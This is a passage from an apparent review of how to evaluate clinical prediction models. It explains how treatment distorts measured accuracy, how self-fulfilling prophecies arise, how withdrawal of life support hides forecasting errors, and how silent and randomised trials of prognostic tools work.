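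Ignoring treatment altogether causes the problem seen with asthma. British doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take a statin. Its developers did not account for people who started statins during follow-up, so a person can have a low predicted risk because similar people later took the drug. More data or a more flexible method would not solve this, because the model would still estimate risk under past care.

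### How a harmful model can pass its tests

Using a model can harm patients even if its AUC rises after a hospital adopts it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove this for a simple setting with one treatment that each patient either receives or does not, one yes-or-no outcome, and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before the hospital adopts the model, doctors treat either everyone or nobody. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so treatment changes for one group and stays the same for the other. The mix of patients does not change.

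Here, a model is harmful if a group of patients does worse after its deployment than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a medical centre reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, because it considers the side effects justified for them. The model uses the tumour's growth rate to predict a patient's chance of surviving six months. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive six months, as the model predicts. The centre gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted chance is above 50%. Without radiotherapy, only 15% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months.

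| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow tumours have radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 125 | 0.74 |

Before the change, pairing each of the 100 survivors with each of the 100 patients who died makes 10,000 pairs. In 3,600 of them, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,800, both had the same kind of tumour, and a tie counts as half a correct pair. The AUC is therefore 6,000 out of 10,000, or 0.60. After the change there are 9,375 pairs, of which 5,100 are correct and 3,675 are ties, so the AUC is 0.74. The AUC rose because more of the patients the model ranked lowest died, not because the model improved.

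Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, and in the example by van Amsterdam and colleagues, patients with slow-growing tumours gain nothing from it. The centre could instead have withheld radiotherapy from these patients, sparing 100 people the side effects without causing any additional deaths.

The first main result generalises the example. If a hospital starts giving a treatment only to patients with a good forecast, and the treatment makes no group worse off, the model's AUC cannot fall. If everyone received the treatment before, and the patients who lose it would have benefited, the model is also harmful. Both conclusions hold however high the AUC was beforehand, so a model that passed external validation can still cause this harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects,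 and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

A rising AUC can also be a good sign. In this simple setting, whether it is depends on which patients doctors treated before and which they treat now.

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
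| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

A calibration check would have shown that something had changed at the cancer centre, because the model predicted that 40 patients with fast tumours would survive and only 15 did. But if staff had responded by recalibrating the model, they would have lowered its prediction to 15% and made radiotherapy for these patients look even less worthwhile.

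The second main result is that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, it has not changed the outcome it predicts. If the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive, good calibration at both times means that 40% survived under the old policy and 40% survive under the new one. So either doctors treat these patients as before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to their survival.

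Such a model can be useful for treatment decisions when the treatment has side effects or is expensive, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless. If the centre had withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated everyone or nobody. In most hospitals, doctors already treat only some patients, and models use many features. Patients with the same predicted risk may then respond differently to treatment, so a gain for some could cancel out a loss for others and leave calibration unchanged. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, and they recommend the table only for judging a model that a hospital has already introduced without proper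 evaluation. Their results show that a good AUC cannot establish that a model is safe to use, but they do not show how often hospitals use harmful models.

### When falling accuracy means success

The opposite mistake is to abandon a model that helps. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% risk of a heart attack, another 100 each have a 10% risk, and nobody takes a preventive drug. A model predicts these risks correctly, and doctors start giving the drug to the high-risk group, which halves that group's risk.

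| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 50 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

Every measure of accuracy has got worse because the drug prevented 20 heart attacks. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success. Staff who see only the accuracy figures cannot tell this decline from one caused by a real fault, such as a model that overstates risk because the patients have become healthier. Recalibration could undo the benefit. If doctors prescribe the drug above a risk of 25%, a recalibrated model would estimate the high-risk group's risk at 20%, doctors would stop prescribing the drug, and it would no longer prevent the 20 heart attacks.

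Treatment prompted by a model's alerts can greatly distort the model's measured accuracy. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients receiving an effective intervention by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity (the share of events the model flags) was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

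A hospital can avoid the distortion by hiding the model's output for a random group of patients and measuring accuracy only in them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, describes this approach but notes that it can be hard to carry out. Once staff rely on a model, withholding it may put patients at risk. The hospital could instead track whether patients do better, but even when the predictions are accurate, outcomes may not improve because doctors ignore the alerts or have no effective treatment to offer. Outcomes may also improve for reasons unrelated to the model.

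Ansari and colleagues propose counting the events that treatment prevented as well as those that occurred. In the example, 20 of the 100 flagged people had a heart attack and the drug prevented another 20, so the corrected positive predictive value is 40%, as before. To make this correction, the hospital needs to know how well the drug works in these patients. If it estimates this from its own records, they must include everything that influenced both who received the drug and who had a heart attack, and nobody can verify that from the records. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and it does not yet cover models that make repeated predictions for the same patient.

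Another option, from *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), is to measure performance among patients with the same characteristics, so that the result does not depend on how often doctors treat them. One version assumes that, among such patients, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to underlying risk. According to Ansari and colleagues, a procedure of this kind becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more. If doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients are left to compare.

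### When a poor forecast ends life support

Doctors who withhold a useful drug can eventually notice the mistake, because some patients will do unexpectedly well without it. They lose this chance when they withdraw life support, because nearly every patient then dies. Many patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors try to predict who will recover. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* identifies withdrawal of treatment after a poor prognosis as the most common cause of death in these patients. *Burying our mistakes* reports that, after acute brain injury in general, as many as 70% of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support.

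Doctors usually make these forecasts by interpreting several tests rather than by using a fitted model. But a model built from the same patients' records will reproduce any mistakes the doctors made.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* why those mistakes stay hidden. When treatment is stopped after a poor forecast, some patients die who would have recovered if it had continued. Others would not have recovered anyway, so the forecast affects only how and when they die. The records show a poor forecast followed by death for both groups, so researchers cannot use these cases to work out how often the forecast is wrong.

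The error can also spread to new tests, even when researchers hide a new test's results from the treating doctors. An established test may wrongly indicate a poor outcome and lead the doctors to withdraw treatment. If the new test made the same mistake, the patient's death will count as a correct prediction. Hiding the results therefore gives partial protection, but in a review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported doing it.

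Retraining can make a model's error worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will not show it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts have influenced, which would limit the problem but leave less data to learn from.

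Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients who died might have recovered. They asked 38 experts to review the records of 1,431 people who had died in one centre's care. In 867 cases, staff had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after limits on treatment. For each patient, three or four experts estimated the chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

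In 64% of cases, at least one expert put this chance at 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did. In 14% of cases, at least one expert put it at 10% or more, and in about 1% all of them did. The 64% figure depends heavily on the low threshold and on the most optimistic expert in each group. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates. Still, in nearly half of the cases the experts disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%, so researchers who record all these deaths as inevitable are assuming a certainty that the experts did not share.

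*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Of the 29 tested patients who later did well, 5 had absent pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week, which would have wrongly indicated a poor outcome. Sixteen patients had at least two unfavourable results by day 14 from tests of reflexes, brain activity, nerve signals and a blood marker of brain damage, and none of them did well.

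This supports the guidelines, which recommend combining several tests, but the numbers are small. For brain activity and reflexes together, the confidence interval allows a false-positive rate of up to 17%. The treating doctors knew the results, and the study left out patients from whom they had withdrawn life support early. The excluded patients had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment, which makes it less likely that many of the excluded patients would have recovered. Goetze and colleagues also cite studies from South Korea and Italy, where early withdrawal was rare or absent. Those studies found no false positives for any recommended pair of tests. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* reports no unexpected late recovery among patients who remained on life support despite poor findings.

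The evidence is therefore much stronger for a forecast based on several tests in the second week than for one based on a single early test. However, any given pair of tests identified fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did poorly, so the benefit of waiting is limited.

*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of studies on severe brain injury, reports that withdrawal often occurs within days of admission, although the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours. In one study it cites, 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a favourable outcome six months later. Some trials now have rules to prevent premature withdrawal. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest, bars staff from withdrawing life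 support because they presume a poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours. The assessing doctor does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Developers can avoid much of the confusion by stating which treatment a prediction assumes. This approach, known as prediction under interventions, estimates

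risk under plan a = Pr(Tᵃ < t | x)

Here x is the list of the patient's characteristics, t is the horizon, and Tᵃ is the time when the event would occur if the patient followed treatment plan a. A doctor can estimate the treatment effect by comparing the risks under two plans. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, made such predictions with data on 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The average risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one.

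No patient follows both plans, so researchers have to estimate at least one of these risks from other people. Randomised trials are the best source because chance decides who gets the treatment, so ordinary prediction methods are sufficient. But trials often exclude older or sicker patients, and few are large enough to show how the effect varies between individuals. Some researchers therefore take the treatment effect from trials and the untreated risk from routine records, assuming that the effect is the same in both groups of patients. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) also fixes the treatment effects in advance, and recommends testing how well the predictions perform if the true effects are 10% or 20% larger or smaller.

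Estimating everything from routine records requires stronger assumptions:

- **No unmeasured confounding:** the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- **Positivity:** every kind of patient had some chance of following each plan.
- **Consistency:** a patient who in fact followed a plan had the outcome that the plan would produce, which requires a clear definition of the treatment.

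The cancer centre's records would fail the second condition. All its patients had radiotherapy, so no statistical method could have found from those records that only 15% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive without it. The centre would have needed a trial or data from elsewhere.

Testing such predictions is also harder than an ordinary external validation. To test the predicted risk without a transplant, Keogh and van Geloven end a patient's follow-up at transplant, as if the patient had moved abroad like Ben in the earlier example. Patients who receive a transplant differ from those who do not, so the researchers shift the weight of transplanted patients to similar patients still waiting, as in the correction for informative censoring. They then use these weights to calculate calibration, the c-index and the Brier score.

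Testing the prediction only on people who never had a transplant is simpler but can give the wrong answer. In simulations, it made a correct model look badly calibrated, while the weighted method gave the right result. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated the assumptions, their weighted method was also biased, but less than the simpler one in 58 of 64 comparisons.

On the transplant data, the c-index was 0.749 for the risk without a transplant but only 0.561 for the risk with one. The model ranked patients fairly well by their risk of dying while waiting, but little better than chance by their risk after surgery. Testing the two groups together would have hidden this difference. A 2021 review found that none of 13 studies of prediction under interventions had assessed how well the predictions performed. As with net benefit, only a trial can show whether using such a model helps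 patients.

### When baseline risk is a fair guide

This extra work is unnecessary for some treatments, because they cut everyone's risk by roughly the same proportion, as is usually assumed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, for instance, expect cholesterol-lowering drugs to help everyone, but people at high cardiovascular risk the most.

Past treatment distorts the prediction here too, but often only slightly. Suppose a model gives a group of people a 10% risk, and half of similar people in the development data took a drug that lowers risk by a quarter. The drug lowered the average risk of those similar people to 87.5% of its untreated level, so the untreated risk is 10% divided by 0.875, or 11.4%. An error of this size matters only for people close to the treatment threshold. The error for pneumonia patients with asthma was far more dangerous because nearly all of them had received a very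 effective treatment.

The assumption of a constant proportional benefit is least safe for the sickest patients. As Balcarcel and colleagues point out, a high risk of death can mean that ECMO is futile, as in end-stage heart failure when the patient cannot have a transplant, or that the patient has much to gain from it. A model that predicts only the risk of death does not distinguish between these patients.

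The assumption also does not support the cancer centre's policy. If radiotherapy prevented the same proportion of deaths in both groups, patients with fast tumours would gain more from it, because more of them would die without it. Before withholding a treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, a hospital needs evidence that the treatment helps them too little to justify its harms or costs, and an accurate prognosis does not provide that evidence.

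## What do silent running and clinical trials add?

A hospital can test a model on its current patients before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and its predictions are recorded but not shown to the staff giving care. Tests on past records use a finished dataset, in which every laboratory result has already arrived. On a live ward, the model's software has to identify the patient in each bed, use whatever data exist at that moment and finish its calculation while the prediction is still useful.

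At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a silent trial revealed a fault that tests on the old data had not shown. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts which infants will need surgery for a blockage. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that the AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset but 0.50 on the 523 kidneys in the silent trial, where the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold. The cause was a change in file format from JPEG to PNG. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before, but adding age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version of the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

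Many models pass such a test. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (2020) covered 75,247 hospitalizations and found that a model that predicts death in hospital performed about as well on new patients as on past records, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.89.

### Ninety days in a children's intensive care unit

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran a silent trial of a prognostic model from January to April 2026. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which uses 550 items from the electronic record to predict, every 30 minutes, whether a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate. Deterioration meant resuscitation, connection to an ECMO machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned breathing tube. Among 1,005 patients, the researchers counted 99 such events.

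| | Past records, 2021–2022 | Silent trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events flagged 1 to 24 hours ahead | 80% | 73% |
| Alerts per patient per day | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Positive predictive value per admission | 11% | 12% |

The lower share of events flagged may be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 64% to 81%. The positive predictive value per alert was only 4%, so staff would have answered about 25 alerts for every one followed by an event. The unit usually held about 96 patients, which suggests roughly 20 alerts a day.

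The trial also provided information that past records do not contain. A typical run took eight minutes to collect the data and calculate the risks, but 18 runs took longer than the 30 minutes between predictions. Requests to the record system sometimes failed, and the program then used the last data it had saved. The vendor's version of the standard interface for exchanging health records could not list the patients currently in the unit or the drugs nurses had just given, so the team also had to use the vendor's proprietary interface.

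On past records, a 12-variable version of the model was significantly less accurate at ranking patients than the full model. In the live test, it flagged 69% of events with the same number of alerts as the full model, and the difference in events flagged was not significant. The test included only 99 events, which could have been too few to detect a modest difference, but a hospital with little technical support might still prefer the smaller version because it depends on fewer data feeds.

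Tweedy and colleagues found that the model was weakest soon after a child arrived. Half of the events it missed came within about 25 hours of admission, while half of those it caught came within about 151 hours. It also flagged 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. There were too few events to tell whether that gap was real, so it needs checking in a longer run.

Twice a day, the unit's staff meet to name the children they think may deteriorate. Their lists covered 23% of the events, and an older rule-based tool predicted 39%. This comparison may be biased in the new model's favor, because staff could act on their own lists and the older tool's warnings, and any events they prevented weren't counted. Staff couldn't see the new model's predictions, so its alerts didn't prevent any events.

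### What hospitals check, and what they leave out

A live run lets a hospital judge whether it would accept the number of alerts. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* tested a survival model on 2,625 patients, of whom 86 deteriorated. The model's amber alert was right 45% of the time and caught 20% of the events. The existing NEWS2 score, at a threshold of 7, was right 16% of the time and caught 38%. With the survival model, ward staff would get far fewer false alarms but would have to find more of the deteriorating patients themselves.

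The test should include the alerts as staff will receive them, because a silent trial of the raw scores would not show the loss of accuracy that Tuttle and colleagues found when they muted repeated alerts.

Researchers have no agreed way to run a silent trial. Tikhomirov and colleagues' *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 silent trials among 891 articles. Most reported the AUC and similar measures. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients at the time, and few examined how staff would work with the model. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden, one of the researchers, says she wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. She leads a project to write guidance on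 silent trials.

Unlike every later test, a silent trial keeps the predictions from affecting treatment, so they cannot distort the outcomes used to judge them. The heart attack model in the previous section had this problem. But because staff don't act on the predictions, a silent trial cannot show what they would do with one or whether patients would benefit.

### Small live studies

The next step is a small study in which a few clinicians use the model with real patients while researchers watch closely. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, lists 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones that researchers should report from such a study. These include who the users were and how they were trained, how often they disagreed with the model and why, any errors that could have harmed patients, how easy the system was to use, and every change made to it during the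 study.

These studies are too small to measure an effect on survival, but they help researchers find problems while they can still fix them. If nurses ignore an alert because it appears on a screen they rarely open, the team can move it. Making the same change halfway through a large trial would leave researchers unsure which version they had tested. DECIDE-AI covers only reporting and sets no standard for how well a model must perform before a larger trial begins.

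### Whom to randomise

An impact study needs a comparison group, and the simplest is patients treated at the same hospital before it adopted the model. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events at the same time can seriously confound such before-and-after studies. For example, a hospital that installs an alert may also hire nurses or launch a sepsis campaign in the same year.

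Randomising individual patients solves this, because chance then decides whose doctor sees a prediction. But it works badly if the model changes how doctors think about all their patients. A doctor who receives risk estimates for half her patients may start to consider the prognosis of the other half too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers therefore assign whole wards, clinics or groups of doctors. The price is a loss of precision, since patients on one ward resemble each other and share the same staff. With equal clusters of m patients, the trial needs more patients by a factor of

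design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. If 74 wards have about 820 patients each and ρ is only 0.001, the design effect is about 1.8. The roughly 61,000 patients then provide as much information as about 33,000 randomised individually.

A stepped-wedge trial is a cluster trial in which every cluster eventually gets the model, each at a randomly assigned time. It suits a health system that has already decided to introduce a model but cannot start everywhere at once. The University of Pennsylvania used this design for eight groups of cancer clinics.

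| Clinic groups | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | Usual care | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Next two | Usual care | Usual care | Model | Model | Model |
| Next two | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Model | Model |
| Last two | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Model |

Researchers can compare each group with itself and with groups that have not yet started. But most of the usual care comes early and most of the care with the model comes late, so they have to correct for anything else that changed over time, and an error in that correction makes the estimated effect wrong.

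### Survival estimates and conversations about dying

In the SUPPORT trial (1995), doctors received good survival estimates, but care barely changed. The trial randomised groups of doctors treating 4,804 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's estimated chance of survival over the next six months. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients, families and doctors about the prognosis and the patient's wishes. In this group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. The intervention did not lead doctors to write do-not-resuscitate orders earlier, and it did not reduce pain, hospital costs or the time patients spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died.

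The Pennsylvania trial had a narrower aim, to get cancer doctors to talk with patients about their prognosis and wishes. Its model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 180 days. The model had first run silently on 24,582 patients, of whom 4.2% died in that time, according to Physician's Weekly. A 40% risk threshold would have flagged 2.5% of the patients.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, used a lower risk threshold of 10% but limited the workload. Each week, clinicians received a list of up to six upcoming patients who met the threshold and had the highest risk. On the morning of the appointment, clinicians got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had opted out. A weekly email compared their number of conversations with their colleagues'.

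In the trial of 14,607 patients, clinicians documented a conversation in 15.2% of encounters with high-risk patients, up from 3.6%. The model had run silently during the control periods, so the researchers could compare patients selected in the same way. Conversations also became more common among patients the model had not flagged, which supports the choice to randomise clinics rather than patients. The trial can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the reminders.

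*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found that the increase in conversations lasted. The table shows the care given to patients who died.

| | Control | With model and reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Documented conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
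| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Hospice care | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |

Only the conversations and the late cancer treatment changed significantly, and the treatment result is fragile. The raw figures correspond to about 30% lower odds of late treatment, while the estimate corrected for clinic and date is 75% lower odds. Most of the apparent effect therefore depends on the correction, and only 24 control patients had received late treatment. Among patients the model had flagged, the rates were 8.3% against 7.2%, which was not a significant difference. From week 17, no clinic was still giving usual care. The trial did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

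Later studies also found more conversations. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, a non-randomised study, hospital doctors who received a message that a patient was at high risk of dying within 30 days were five times as likely to discuss goals of care as doctors who received no message about matched patients. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a randomised trial of 4,450 patients, found only a marginal gain from prompting both clinicians and patients, compared with an active control.

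### Alerts for patients who are getting worse

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, introduced its deterioration alert at 19 hospitals one after another. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the records of flagged patients and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team when a patient needed attention. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared flagged patients with patients at hospitals without the system yet who would have triggered an alert.

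Kaiser Permanente (2020) reported that 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert with the system and 20.4% without it, a relative reduction of 23%. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Escobar and colleagues estimated the reduction at 16%, with a confidence interval from 10% to 22%. Those differences therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the raw reduction. Kaiser did not randomise the order in which hospitals adopted the system, so unrecorded differences could account for some of the rest.

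The strongest evidence for an alert on hospital wards comes from the CONCERN trial, whose design Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) set out in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks on them more often and at unusual hours. The CONCERN model turns this pattern into an hourly risk score that the whole team can see, as described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. CONCERN deliberately relies on clinicians' suspicions, although doing so was a weakness in the first Epic sepsis model. The score may alert a doctor to a worry that the nurse already has.

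Researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* gives the adjusted reduction as 35.6% and reports that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care became about a quarter more common. These transfers may be how the score saved lives, but they also increase demand for intensive care. In a commentary on the trial, the clinician Peter Liu advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they introduce such a system. A reduction of more than a third is large for a score that does not itself treat patients, so a second trial elsewhere would be valuable.

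In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. Their trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. In the alert group, doctors received a warning when the model found a high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group, a relative reduction of 17%, though the confidence interval ran from 1% to 30%. The benefit was concentrated in patients with a high-risk recording, whose risk of death fell by 31%. These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group, which is consistent with the alert working by changing treatment.

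Other alerts have made no difference to survival. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of 46 papers, found only one randomised trial. In that trial of more than 19,000 patients, alerts went to a nurse manager, and flagged patients were just as likely to die or need intensive care as those in the control group. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries*, a 2026 review, found five studies of simpler scores, none of which showed a significant effect on deaths. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from combining warning scores with rapid-response teams.

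*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials in which sepsis alerts sped up treatment. In an emergency department, a flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours among 598 patients. Median time alive and out of hospital over 28 days also increased, from 22.5 to 24.1 days. In a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes because staff there were already fast.

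### Why some models help patients

The usual explanation is that an alert helps when it leads to a specific response, someone has time to carry it out, and the treatment works. Kaiser paid nurses to review every alert, and the emergency department alerted the person who prepares the antibiotics. Kaiser credits the workflow and the cooperation between doctors and nurses as well as the software.

The trials support this explanation only weakly. SUPPORT also provided a trained nurse who had time for the task, but little changed. Rapid-response teams exist to carry out a defined response, yet the Cochrane review found no consistent benefit from pairing them with warning scores. The successful and unsuccessful studies also differed in their models, patients, hospitals and decades, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered. None of the trials tested the explanation directly by giving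 the same model to two groups of wards and a response team to only one.

Published trials probably also make models look more helpful than they are. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 81% of 86 trials reported a positive result on their main outcome, but researchers are more likely to publish a trial that succeeded. Most of those trials also tested systems for reading medical images.

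### Installed, seen, followed, treated

Many hospitals introduce a model without a trial and later want to know from their records whether it helped. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* that "using the model" can refer to several events, some of which hospitals record better than others.

| Step | What has happened | What records usually show |
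|---|---|---|
| Installed | The hospital has switched the model on | The date |
| Seen | A clinician considered the output for this patient | Often nothing, or only that it appeared on a screen |
| Followed | The clinician decided to do what the model recommended | Rarely recorded separately |
| Treated | The patient received the treatment | Usually recorded |

Researchers can recalculate what the model would have recommended and check whether the patient received that treatment, but this does not show whether the doctor followed the model. The doctor may have chosen the same treatment without opening the alert, or may have followed the recommendation and prescribed a drug that the patient refused.

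Even an accurate adherence rate does not determine the model's effect on outcomes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the model recommends treatment for two equally large groups. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. Suppose each group has 100 patients and doctors follow the recommendation for 140 of the 200, or 70%. If 90 of those 140 patients are in the first group, treatment prevents 18 bad outcomes, but if only 50 are, it prevents 10.

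Comparing patients whose doctors followed an alert with patients whose doctors did not is especially risky. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 study, covered 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. It put patients in the alert group if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours and counted everyone else as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the alert group and 2.07% of the usual-care group, and the researchers concluded that the alerts were associated with fewer arrests. But staff may have had reasons not to reassess some patients, for example because they were already dying, and statistical adjustment cannot correct for such reasons if nobody recorded them. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would also count as usual care unless the researchers excluded such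 cases.

The Kaiser study avoided this problem by comparing hospitals with and without the system, regardless of how staff responded to alerts. Its result covers the whole programme, including alerts that staff ignored, which is what a hospital considering a similar programme needs to know.

Researchers can also use a fixed threshold to form comparable groups. At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 or more sends an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who then meet and work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who were almost equally ill but triggered no alert. Emergencies such as a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid-response team were about 10 percentage points less common just above the threshold, with a confidence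 interval from 1 to 20. The result applies only to patients near the threshold. Staff also decide when to call the team, so the alert may have changed how readily they call as well as the patients' health.

Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals record whether a clinician reviewed the prediction, what the clinician intended, what treatment followed and, if it differed from what was intended, why. Their conceptual framework defines the comparison researchers want to make but gives no method for estimating the result. It does not yet cover models that make repeated predictions or change over time.

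### Does every model need a trial?

The argument for requiring a trial is that no earlier test shows whether patients do better when doctors use the model. In SUPPORT, doctors had good estimates and hardly changed what they did. The radiotherapy model in the previous section would have passed its accuracy checks while more patients died. Doctors would not prescribe a new drug with as little evidence behind it as most prognostic models have.

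One objection is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two death rates p₁ and p₂, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

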